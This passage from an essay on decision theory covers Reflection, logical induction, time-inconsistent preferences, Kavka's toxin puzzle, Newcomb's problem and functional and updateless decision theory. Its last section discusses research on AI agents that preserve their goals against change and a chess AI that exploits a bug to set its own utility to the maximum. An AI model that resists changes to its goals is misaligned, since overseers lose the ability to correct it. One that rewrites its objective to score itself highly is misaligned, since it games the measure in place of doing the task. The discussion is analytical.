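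Briggs repairs Reflection by requiring it only of an agent that is certain it will update correctly on true evidence. Other agents should correct for the error they expect. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you think he is guessing if he doesn't know. He is so eloquent that if he says "heads" you will become certain of heads. Your current degree of belief in heads, conditional on his saying "heads", should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. You should therefore subtract 0.05 from your future belief of 1 to correct for the expected error.

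Some supposed exceptions turn out not to be exceptions. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery, but who knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, which seems right, because their record is evidence she already has. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

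Reflection, with Briggs's qualification, implies that if an agent with full facts is certain of A, and certain that it will update correctly on true evidence, it must also be certain that it will go on believing A. So if it foresees a change in its beliefs about the facts, it must expect to forget something, to reason badly, to receive false evidence, or to end up like the traveller in Shangri-La. Knowing all the facts now doesn't rule out any of these later. Aquinas avoids the problem by assuming that an angel always has in mind everything it can know by nature, but that is a claim about whether its knowledge lasts as well as how much it knows.

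### Facts without all their consequences

These results also assume that the agent has already drawn every inference it can from what it knows. One of the standard axioms of probability gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so an agent that obeys the axioms is already certain of every theorem of arithmetic. If someone tells it the product of two huge primes, it must immediately know both primes. No calculation could change its mind, so by Good's formula calculation has no value to it. People clearly do benefit from calculation, which is why they pay for computers.

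*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm for reasoners that can't do all their calculations at once. The algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and refines these probabilities over time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain the algorithm using a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy or sell, so a probability of 50 per cent means a price of 50 cents.

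The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that can risk only a limited amount could make unlimited profits from it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Suppose the reasoner receives a long series of products of two huge primes, and for each one it prices the statement "the smaller prime ends in 7" at 50 cents. Huge primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. A trader who knew only this could sell every share at 50 cents, pay out 25 cents on average, and make unlimited profits without factoring any of the products. To meet the criterion, the reasoner must lower its prices towards 25 cents. When it factors one of the products, the price for that product moves to $1 or $0.

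According to *Logical Induction*, such a reasoner learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it has the resources to check the statements. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so it allows individual errors and sets no deadline for getting any particular statement right.

An agent with all the facts can therefore keep changing its mind as long as it has calculations to finish, and it may have good reason to keep calculating. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds when the agent only thinks and receives no evidence, provided that it trusts the coming change in its beliefs in roughly the way Reflection requires. Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors also strongly trust their own reasoning.

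### Possibilities missing from the list

The Bayesian rule redistributes belief over a fixed list of possibilities and has no step for adding a new one. This creates a difficulty that Eells discusses in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*. If an agent already knows E, then P(E) = 1 and P(T|E) = P(T), so E can't raise the probability of any theory T. But people often count a known fact in favour of a theory invented later. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and many of them took this as strong support for the theory.

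The list can omit options as well as theories. Suppose Ruth has weighed the city job against the job at home, knowing everything about both. On Wednesday it occurs to her that she could ask the city firm to let her work two days a week from her parents' town. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the same set of acts before and after the evidence comes in.

A defender of finality can answer that this arrangement was always possible, so an agent with all the facts and full attention would have considered it on Monday. That is correct, but it makes complete information much harder to achieve than it looks in a formal model, where an agent only needs to be certain which of the listed possibilities is the actual one, and the list may be short.

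### Strotz's inconsistent planner

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. He leaves out all risk, so she knows what she will have and what she will want. He finds that, in general, she will not keep to the plan if she is free to reconsider it.

This is because she discounts, meaning that she gives a benefit less weight the further away it is. Suppose an agent values a reward of size A that is D days away at A / (1 + 0.2D), and can choose either a reward of 100 on day 30 or one of 110 on day 31.

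| Seen from | 100 on day 30 | 110 on day 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 100 / 7 = 14.3 | 110 / 7.2 = 15.3 |
| Day 25 | 100 / 2 = 50 | 110 / 2.2 = 50 |
| Day 30 | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 1.2 = 91.7 |

At first the agent prefers to wait for the 110. By day 25 it is indifferent between the two, and after that it prefers the 100. It has learned nothing about either reward in the meantime, and it could have worked out this table on day 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological research suggests that the preferences of people and other animals often reverse this way.

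An agent that discounts at a constant rate never reverses its preference. If the value of a reward falls by 5 per cent for each day of delay, then on day 0 the 100 is worth 21.5 and the 110 is worth 22.4. On day 30 they are worth 100 and 104.5. Both values have grown by the same factor, so the 110 stays ahead. Strotz proved that a person who weights dates by how far away they are will be consistent only if she discounts at a constant rate, which may be zero. Giving extra weight to a particular calendar date doesn't cause reversals. For example, someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday has a reason that doesn't grow stronger as the day approaches.

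Learning that it is now day 30 changes an agent's choice only if the agent gives extra weight to whatever is close. An agent with a constant discount rate learns the same thing and doesn't switch.

It is harder to say whether the agent's final aim has changed. The agent uses the same formula throughout, and only D changes. Strotz, however, describes the man who abandons yesterday's plan as "a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function shifted forward in time. On either description, the example refutes the claim that revision requires new information, because the agent's judgement about which reward is better has changed without any. Whether it also refutes the claim for final aims depends on whether wanting things soon counts as one aim or as a new one each day.

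A follower of Aquinas could reply that impatience comes from the body, so angels don't have it. Strotz supposed that most people are born impatient and that their parents train them out of it. But the arithmetic also applies to agents without bodies, and impatience may not be the only cause of inconsistency. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being at each future time, not just her pleasures then, and that this necessarily makes her inconsistent.

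For example, suppose a woman gives tomorrow's well-being a weight of 0.4 and the following day's a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and will weigh her future the same way on each later day. A pleasure tomorrow counts for 0.4, while a pleasure the day after counts for 0.16 directly plus 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 because she will also care about it tomorrow, for a total of 0.32. If she can have a pleasure of 1 tomorrow or 1.5 the day after, she now prefers to wait for the larger one, since 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48 is more than 0.4. Tomorrow she will prefer the smaller one, since it will count for 1 and the larger one for 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

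### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that on day 0 a bank offers the agent in the table a locked account that pays 108 on day 31 and nothing before then. The agent's choice depends on how it plans.

A naive agent turns the account down because it expects to wait for the 110, but on day 30 it takes the 100. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do on day 30 and considers only the outcomes it will reach. On day 0 it values the account at 108 / 7.2 = 15.0 and the 100 it would otherwise take at 14.3, so it opens the account. A resolute agent turns the account down, waits on day 30 because that was its plan, and receives the 110.

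An agent with full facts can't be naive, because it knows what it will do on day 30. If no bank offers it an account and it isn't resolute, it will plan from the start to take the 100, and then take it. An observer would never see it abandon a plan, although its preference between the two rewards would still reverse.

According to Strotz, a sophisticated agent can either bind itself in advance or choose the best plan that it will actually follow. He bound himself by having his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He thought that people don't bind themselves more often mainly because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and so will give something up to keep their options open. Under certainty, he says, an agent whose preferences will reverse always prefers to bind itself. If so,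 complete information would give such an agent more reason to make its choices irreversible.

The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen disagreed about whether it is rational to be resolute. Bradley and Stefansson describe this dispute as part of a debate about attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where it can choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Beforehand, it compares a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 with a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and it may prefer the latter. If it reaches the second stage, it may prefer the certain 3,000 and want to abandon its plan.

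Hammond held that a rational agent considers only the consequences still open to it, and chooses at each point as it would if the problem began there. If its preferences would then make it abandon its own plan, he thought those preferences were irrational. McClennen thought the agent could rationally keep such preferences and carry out the plan anyway. He held that a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, and that a way that lets it stick to a good plan may serve them better than reconsidering the plan at every step.

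Hammond's principle requires the agent in the table to take the 100 on day 30, while McClennen's allows it to wait. Strotz sides with Hammond, saying it isn't rational to obey a plan just because it once looked best. McClennen can point out that the resolute agent ends up with the most money, but by the agent's own valuation on day 30, waiting means giving up 100 for something worth 91.7. The resolute agent therefore does better only if its valuation on day 0 has some authority over its valuation on day 30.

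Michael Bratman answers by asking how the agent will see the matter when the plan is over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who keeps spending the money she meant to save for retirement and later regrets it. Her earlier and later judgements agree, and she judges differently only when the money is within reach. That seems a good reason to discount the judgement she makes then, although Bratman allows that regret can sometimes be misguided. He has since suggested that a rational agent may be under pressure to change the preference itself, in which case it would wait on day 30 because it wanted to. McClennen's view goes further, implying that a rational person would drink Kavka's toxin even after the money had arrived, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

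## Commitment and the stability of decision rules

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars for intending to drink a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner finds at midnight tonight that you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, he will put the money in your account in the morning. You can then change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

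You know all of this when you sign the contract, and nothing has to surprise you before the afternoon. Your tastes don't have to change either, since you would accept a day's illness for a million dollars at any point. But by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking will only make you ill. Of the six ways you could change your mind, the only one left is a change in which action benefits you.

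### Whether you can intend to drink

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, thinks that winning the money is impossible, or at least extremely difficult. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, you don't intend to drink. Hiring a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink the toxin would give you an excellent reason to drink it, but the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Telling yourself "I will drink that toxin" doesn't help either, because Kavka takes an intention to be a disposition to act based on reasons for acting, not an order you give yourself. The money gives you a strong reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to actually drink. He concludes that reasons for action limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

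On this account, a fully informed agent never decides to drink, because it foresees at midnight that it would not drink in the afternoon. Its plans are stable because it has no such decision to reverse, but it forgoes the million dollars.

According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019), philosophers of action expect Kavka's toxin puzzle to reveal some limit on which intentions a person can form, but disagree about what the limit is. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy, 2009) breaks Kavka's argument into steps, one of which is that a person can't intend to do something they rightly believe to be fundamentally irrational. Gauthier accepts that step but denies that drinking the toxin is irrational.

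*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) starts with a story about two farmers. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would both do better to harvest together. You will help me if you expect me to help you in return. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once my crops are in I will gain nothing by helping you. You know this, and I can't sincerely assure you that I will help, so we each harvest alone. I want my life to go as well as possible, but it goes worse because I choose every action by asking how well my life will go from then on.

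Gauthier proposes that we judge a way of deliberating by how well it makes our lives go, counting the actions it makes possible as well as the ones it recommends. On this view, when the time comes to act on a commitment, I should keep it if doing so will leave me at least as well off as I would have been had I never made it. A million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, so I should drink the toxin. But suppose I promised to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that I need the time to prepare for an important interview. I would have been better off not promising, so I may break the promise.

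Gauthier points out that people who think it mad to drink the toxin would pay to make themselves drink it. If the billionaire allowed it, they would let someone strap them to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth, set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. Simply deciding to drink it would be cheaper and would let them spend the night in bed.

Levy replies that this shows only that it would be good to be someone who drinks. Gauthier judges the whole course of action, intending to drink and then drinking, by comparing its results with those of never forming the intention. By the same standard, we should judge the drinking by comparing it with not drinking, which has the better result. A rational course of action might therefore contain an irrational step. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier that would rule this out, and he seems right that Gauthier needs one.

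Gauthier's treatment of threats adds to the difficulty. Suppose you and I share the upkeep of a lane, and I threaten to let it fall apart if you stop helping. If you stop anyway and I carry out my threat, I will have no usable lane, which is worse for me than if I had never threatened you. So by Gauthier's test I shouldn't carry it out, and because I know this, I can't sincerely make the threat. But a threat that works never has to be carried out, so someone who could make sincere threats might well be better off than someone who couldn't. If we judge ways of deliberating by what they make possible, it isn't clear why the ability to make sincere threats shouldn't count in favour of carrying them out, as the ability to win a million dollars counts in favour of drinking the toxin.

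### Regret at the end of the plan

Bratman applies the same regret test to the toxin that he applies to people tempted to spend their retirement savings. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the test is whether, at the end of the plan, you would be glad if you had stuck to your resolution and regret it if you hadn't. Saving for retirement passes, but drinking the toxin fails because, with a million dollars in the bank, you would regret drinking it and wouldn't regret leaving it alone. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that you can't form the intention to drink it, while still explaining why people can rationally resist temptation.

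Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, gives a counterexample. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents. You plan to spend a week with your parents first, to show them how much you love them. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, but you can still intend to spend it with them. Hinchman concludes that what matters is how you would look back from a future in which you still make sense of things as you do now, which may not be the future you expect. He also thinks the relevant regret is about having trusted your earlier intention, not about how things turned out.

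This fits the cult case, though it leaves open which changes of outlook continue your present one. Someone who expects parenthood to change her view of the suburbs might reasonably see that change as a continuation of her present outlook or as a break from it. In the example, you also know beforehand that you will come to think the visit was a mistake, but this gives you no reason to cancel it.

Bratman's earlier paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* is about how readily people should reconsider their plans. Reconsidering takes time and makes it harder for others to rely on us, so it is reasonable to have habits of leaving most plans alone, even though we will sometimes keep a plan we would have dropped on reflection. McClennen, who defended resolute choice, argued that this reasoning also supports a habit of sticking to the toxin plan, since a person with the habit could win the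 million dollars. Bratman answers that a reasonable habit gives way when it is obvious that we would do better to change course. Otherwise we would be guilty of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is adopting a rule for its good results and then following it even when we can see that breaking it would have better ones.

Bratman then makes an exception for machines. An engineer designing an intelligent planner can choose whichever strategy of reconsideration works best in the long run, which might be McClennen's. The engineer never has to drink the toxin, and the machine doesn't have to justify both the strategy and the act to itself. This is right for a machine that can't examine its own design. But a machine that could rewrite itself could check whether its strategy still served its purposes, so it would be in the same position as a person with the toxin in front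 of her.

### Newcomb's problem

Skyrms's experimenter with the closed box is running a version of Newcomb's problem. In Yudkowsky's telling, she is the Predictor, a superintelligence from another galaxy. She shows you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You can take both boxes or only the closed one. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. She has already made her prediction, and 99 per cent of her predictions are right.

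People who take one box receive $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000), while people who take both receive $11,000 (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000).

Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would cause. It recommends taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. If *p* is your probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. If you knew everything about the boxes, the argument would be even simpler, because you would see whether the closed box held a million dollars or nothing, and taking both would get you another thousand either way.

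Followers of causal decision theory know that they usually end up poorer, but they reply that the Predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly among them. On their view, a person who takes one box gets $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a person who takes both gets only $1,000 but could not have got more.

The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* traces this reasoning to the general principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. It reports an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts, and causal decision theory appears to violate the version for sequences. If Ahmed is right, causal decision theorists can't appeal to this principle to defend taking both boxes and then ignore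 how well their choices work together.

### What a causal decision theorist would become

Causal decision theory isn't reflectively stable, because agents that follow it would choose to replace it whenever they expected to face a predictor who hadn't examined them yet.

Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory learns at seven in the morning that the Predictor will read its code at eight, fill the boxes, and let it choose at noon. At seven, the program can still change what the Predictor will find. If it leaves its code alone, it expects $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, it expects $990,000. By its own rule, it should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 to rewrite itself. If it waits until noon, it will see no point in changing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes causal decision theory as "unstable under reflection" for this reason.

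The program wouldn't turn itself into something that always takes one box. If the Predictor had read its code at six, nothing the program did at seven could affect the prediction, so the program would want its successor to take both boxes in that case. Arbital's *Son of CDT* (causal decision theory) describes this successor. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, an agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will from then on do whatever would have been best given the causal relations at *t*. The successor responds to predictions that depend on its code as it stands after seven o'clock and ignores correlations that already existed.

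This makes the successor's behaviour depend on an accident of timing. Given two equally accurate predictors, it could cooperate with one and not the other because one read the code an hour earlier, before the rewrite. It would also still give in to some blackmailers who had obtained the original code by then. And if two identical copies of the program would both benefit from rewriting themselves, each may decide against it, because its own rewrite wouldn't cause the other's. Causal decision theory leaves out the fact that identical copies will make the same choice.

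The successor would presumably keep its new rule, since it would judge any later change from the standpoint of seven o'clock. It is therefore more stable than the program that wrote it, but seven o'clock isn't a better standpoint just because the agent stopped changing then. As with goals, an agent's wish to keep its rule doesn't show that the rule is correct.

An agent's wish to abandon a decision rule does not show that the rule is wrong. If someone rich enough paid everyone who became superstitious, becoming superstitious would be sensible, but the superstitions would still be false. Similarly, anyone with enough money could make any decision rule unstable by punishing its followers. A rule is therefore reflectively stable only relative to the situations its followers expect to face; causal decision theory, for example, is stable in a world where nobody reads minds or code.

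### Paying when the benefit can no longer be lost

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces a more familiar kind of problem than Newcomb's, which can seem to reward odd behaviour. She is dying in the desert when a driver stops. He will take her to town if he believes she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he is very good at telling when people are lying. Once she is in town, he can't make her pay.

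If the hitchhiker follows causal decision theory, she will see in town that paying gains her nothing, so she won't pay. She knows this in the desert, and so does the driver, who leaves without her. Suppose he judges people correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that she counts her death as a loss of $1,000,000. People who would pay lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. People who wouldn't pay lose 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Evidential decision theory doesn't help, because by the time she decides whether to pay, she already knows she has survived, so paying would give her no further evidence that she will be rescued.

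The hitchhiker would be better off if she couldn't reconsider. She survives under Gauthier's test, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is much better than never having committed herself and dying in the desert. Under Bratman's test she appears to die, because once safely home she could regret having handed over $1,000 when she didn't have to, just as she could regret drinking the toxin. This reasoning seemed sensible when people who refused to drink only missed out on a prize they had never had, but it is less appealing when it leads to their deaths.

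An agent can keep its commitments without changing its decision theory if its final aims give it a reason to. Kavka grants that you could win the million dollars if you took pride in never releasing yourself from a promise to yourself. Similarly, a hitchhiker who would be ashamed to cheat the man who saved her has a reason to pay him even under causal decision theory. But this works only if the agent already cares about such things, or can come to care about them in time.

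In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009), you are asked to pay without having received anything in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. It lands tails, so he explains the arrangement and asks for $100. Before the toss, being someone who pays had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, but now that the coin has landed tails, its value is −$100.

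If someone had offered you a binding contract to pay before the toss, you would have signed it. A causal decision theorist who heard about the game before the toss would have rewritten itself to pay. But if the mugger tossed the coin before you heard of him, you never had a chance to commit yourself. Under Gauthier's test, applied to this single payment, you don't have to pay, since you would have been $100 better off if you had never been willing to.

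The mugging also distinguishes an agent that has always had all the facts from one that has just acquired them. If you had always known that the coin would land tails, you would never have expected to gain from being willing to pay. You have a reason to pay only if you were once uncertain, and only if the odds you gave then should still guide your choice now that you know the result.

### Choosing a policy before the facts come in

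Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) makes those odds count. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a list of what to do after each thing it might observe. It picks the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and then does whatever the list says. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, P(w) is the starting probability of each, and U(w, π) is how good the result would be in w if the agent followed π. In the mugging, paying after tails scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays. An ordinary agent would first replace P(w) with the probability of w given that the coin landed tails. Paying would then score −100.

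The updateless agent has to see how the coin landed to know which line of its list to follow, but it doesn't let that information change the weights it gave to the possibilities. So it never revises anything. When it appears to change its mind, it is carrying out a conditional plan, like Ruth's plan to take the job unless the office closed.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) defends a related theory. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If two calculators of the same model work out the same sum, they show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if the Predictor predicts my choice by running a copy of my decision procedure, she and I will get the same result. So when I suppose that my function returns "take one box", I must also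 suppose that she predicted it and filled the box.

In "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares claim that agents who follow their theory do better than followers of causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than followers of evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem. In the smoking lesion, a defect causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. A follower of evidential decision theory still avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the defect. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the functional agent does better than both. When it chooses among whole policies instead of single acts, it also pays in counterfactual mugging.

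| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional, choosing policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Doesn't smoke | Smokes |
| Hitchhiker, once in town | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |

An agent that already follows the best policy according to its starting probabilities has little reason to rewrite itself, since the rewritten agent would do the same things. This holds only if other people respond to what the agent would do and not to how it decides. If someone punished agents just for following functional decision theory, those agents would want to follow a different theory. Yudkowsky therefore focuses on what he calls decision-determined problems, where an agent's results depend only on the decisions it makes or would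 make. Critics can say that this restriction selects tests that suit the theory, but it does exclude cases where an agent fails only because someone dislikes its decision rule, which could happen with any rule.

### What the critics say about full information

In a 2018 blog post criticising functional decision theory, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and also followed functional decision theory. If the decision function they share had returned "no children", he probably wouldn't exist, so under the theory he should have children. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the man already exists and his choice won't change that.

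William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives a starker example. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is long dead put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though you can see the bomb and will never meet another predictor.

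Before the prediction, always taking the left box was an excellent policy. People who follow it burn to death once in 10²⁴ cases, while people who always take the right box lose $100 each time. Always taking the right box would be better only if you valued your life at more than $10²⁶. Defenders of the theory conclude that the example is gruesome but that the theory gives the right answer, because almost nobody who follows it will see the bomb.

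MacAskill can accept that the policy was good. He appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of the result of each option should choose the option with the best result. Such an agent should abandon any earlier plan that no longer gives the best result. Applied consistently, the principle also implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money once she is in town, and that the person who has the million dollars should not drink the toxin. Functional decision theorists have to reject it. They can argue that people who follow the principle do worse, and MacAskill can reply, as Levy did to Gauthier, that a good policy may include a foolish act.

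Some defenders of taking the left box answer that when you see the bomb, you can't be sure you are the real person and not the predictor's simulation. If you are the simulation, taking the left box will lead her to leave the bomb out of it. This makes the choice more reasonable, but only because it assumes you lack full information. An agent that knew it wasn't a simulation would need another reason to take the left box.

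MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory gets the results its defenders claim in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might be accurate because she has noticed that people from one country usually take one box. She wouldn't be running anyone's decision procedure, so a functional agent would take both boxes and, if the predictor were accurate enough, usually find the closed one empty. There may also be no fact about whether a predictor is computing the agent's function or a similar one. A defender can accept the first point and say that a prediction based on nationality doesn't depend on what the agent decides. The second is harder to answer, because an agent has to know which processes run its function to know what its decision determines.

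### The race to commit first

If an agent benefits from making commitments, it often benefits from making them before anyone else does. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both drivers throw their wheels out at the same moment, they crash.

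In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who care about consequences will be drawn into races to commit first, which he called the commitment races problem. Each agent wants to commit before learning what the other has done. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who learns that the other has thrown away the steering wheel has a reason to swerve. Each agent therefore has a motive to commit before it has thought very much, and may bind itself to something disastrous.

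For example, suppose that winning is worth 1, swerving 0 and crashing −10. If a driver thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the other will swerve, the expected value of driving straight on is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45. This is more than the 0 she would get by swerving, so she commits herself to driving straight on. If the other driver starts with the same opinion of her, he commits himself too, and they crash, even though each is following the best policy by their starting probabilities.

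Yudkowsky has replied that commitment races happen only between agents that reward others for committing first. Suppose you and another person have $10 to share, and you think $5 each is fair. The other person commits to refusing any offer below $6, and a refusal would leave you both with nothing. You can give him the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. He then gets slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for his fair share. This removes the incentive to make greedy commitments. It works less well when people honestly disagree about what is fair, since each will then sometimes refuse an offer the other considers generous, leaving both with nothing.

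Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that the difficulty has a more basic cause than greed. An agent that refuses to update can't be manipulated through what others let it learn, but it loses some of the benefit of information. Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that nobody else responds to the agent's willingness to use that evidence. In the game of chicken, a driver who is known to swerve when she sees that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel gives opponents a reason to do so. If she drives straight regardless of what she sees, she discourages them, but she will crash into anyone who has already done it.

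An agent could compromise by updating on some information and not the rest, but it must choose which from a starting point that may itself be mistaken. If it chooses too early, it relies on poor probabilities. If it waits for better ones, it may already have learned the fact that gives it a reason to swerve in a game of Chicken. Soto concludes that no general rule escapes this trade-off, and that how much an agent should refuse to update depends on which other agents it expects to meet.

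In the game of chicken, a driver with complete information is especially easy to exploit if she responds to what she knows. Game theorists have noticed that foreseeing an opponent's every move can be a disadvantage if he knows she can do it. He will drive straight on, confident that she has foreseen it and will swerve. She can avoid this only if he also believes that foreseeing his move won't change what she does.

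## Models of agents that can change their own goals

The program that rewrote itself before the Predictor read its code changed how it made decisions but kept its goal of getting money. A program that can edit its own code could also change its goals. In mathematical models of such agents, whether they do so depends less on how much they know than on how they value their own future and on who else can see their goals.

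### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) imagines a chess-playing robot that can rewrite its own software. A better algorithm would help it win games for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong motive to improve itself. But if a careless rewrite altered its goal, the damage would last just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before changing anything, and to write out its goals explicitly so that later versions will serve them.

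He represents a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a utility. His second example is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would actively work against its original goal.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains why an agent would usually keep its goal, using the example of an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI considers preserving ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included goal preservation among the aims that almost any intelligent agent would adopt as a means to its other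 aims.

Omohundro's argument has the same form as Feser's argument about final aims, though Omohundro doesn't discuss angels or make the comparison himself. In both, an agent that considers replacing its aim has to judge the replacement by the aim it already has. Neither argument requires the agent to know much. A paperclip maximiser with false beliefs about steel would protect its goal for the same reason as one that knew everything about steel.

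The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for this reason, its goal must have been all along to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Feser similarly said that living people who seem to abandon a final aim hadn't yet settled on one. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

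### Whether knowing what is right would change the goal

Lindenfors's question matters more if there are moral facts, since an agent with all the facts would know those too. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent agent would reason about ethics better than people do, so it would notice that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and change its goal.

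Häggström replies that an agent can understand a moral claim without caring about it. An AI whose only goal is to win at Go could accept that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments and still kill them to win, because obeying the Commandments is not part of its goal.

Häggström says Müller and Cannon are right only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any agent that learns them is moved to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out. If they do, his argument for goal preservation fails.

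Complete information would settle only part of this dispute. If there are moral truths, a fully informed agent knows them by definition, but it might still not be moved by them. Aquinas and Scotus disagreed about a similar question, whether the will must follow what the intellect judges to be good. If knowing what is right does move every agent, a fully informed agent would already have the right goal, and any change of goal would have happened while it was still learning.

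### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent acts in the world on each turn and chooses the utility function it will use from the next turn on. Each turn is scored between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later turns at a constant rate.

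One example is an AI that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designers want it to look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that makes a certain command change its utility function to one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1.

To see what each kind of agent would do, suppose each turn counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a score of 1 on every turn is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the AI averages 0.6 a turn when it plays properly, which is worth 6 in total. If it changed its utility function, it would stop trying and average only 0.1 a turn by its original utility function, which is worth 1 in total.

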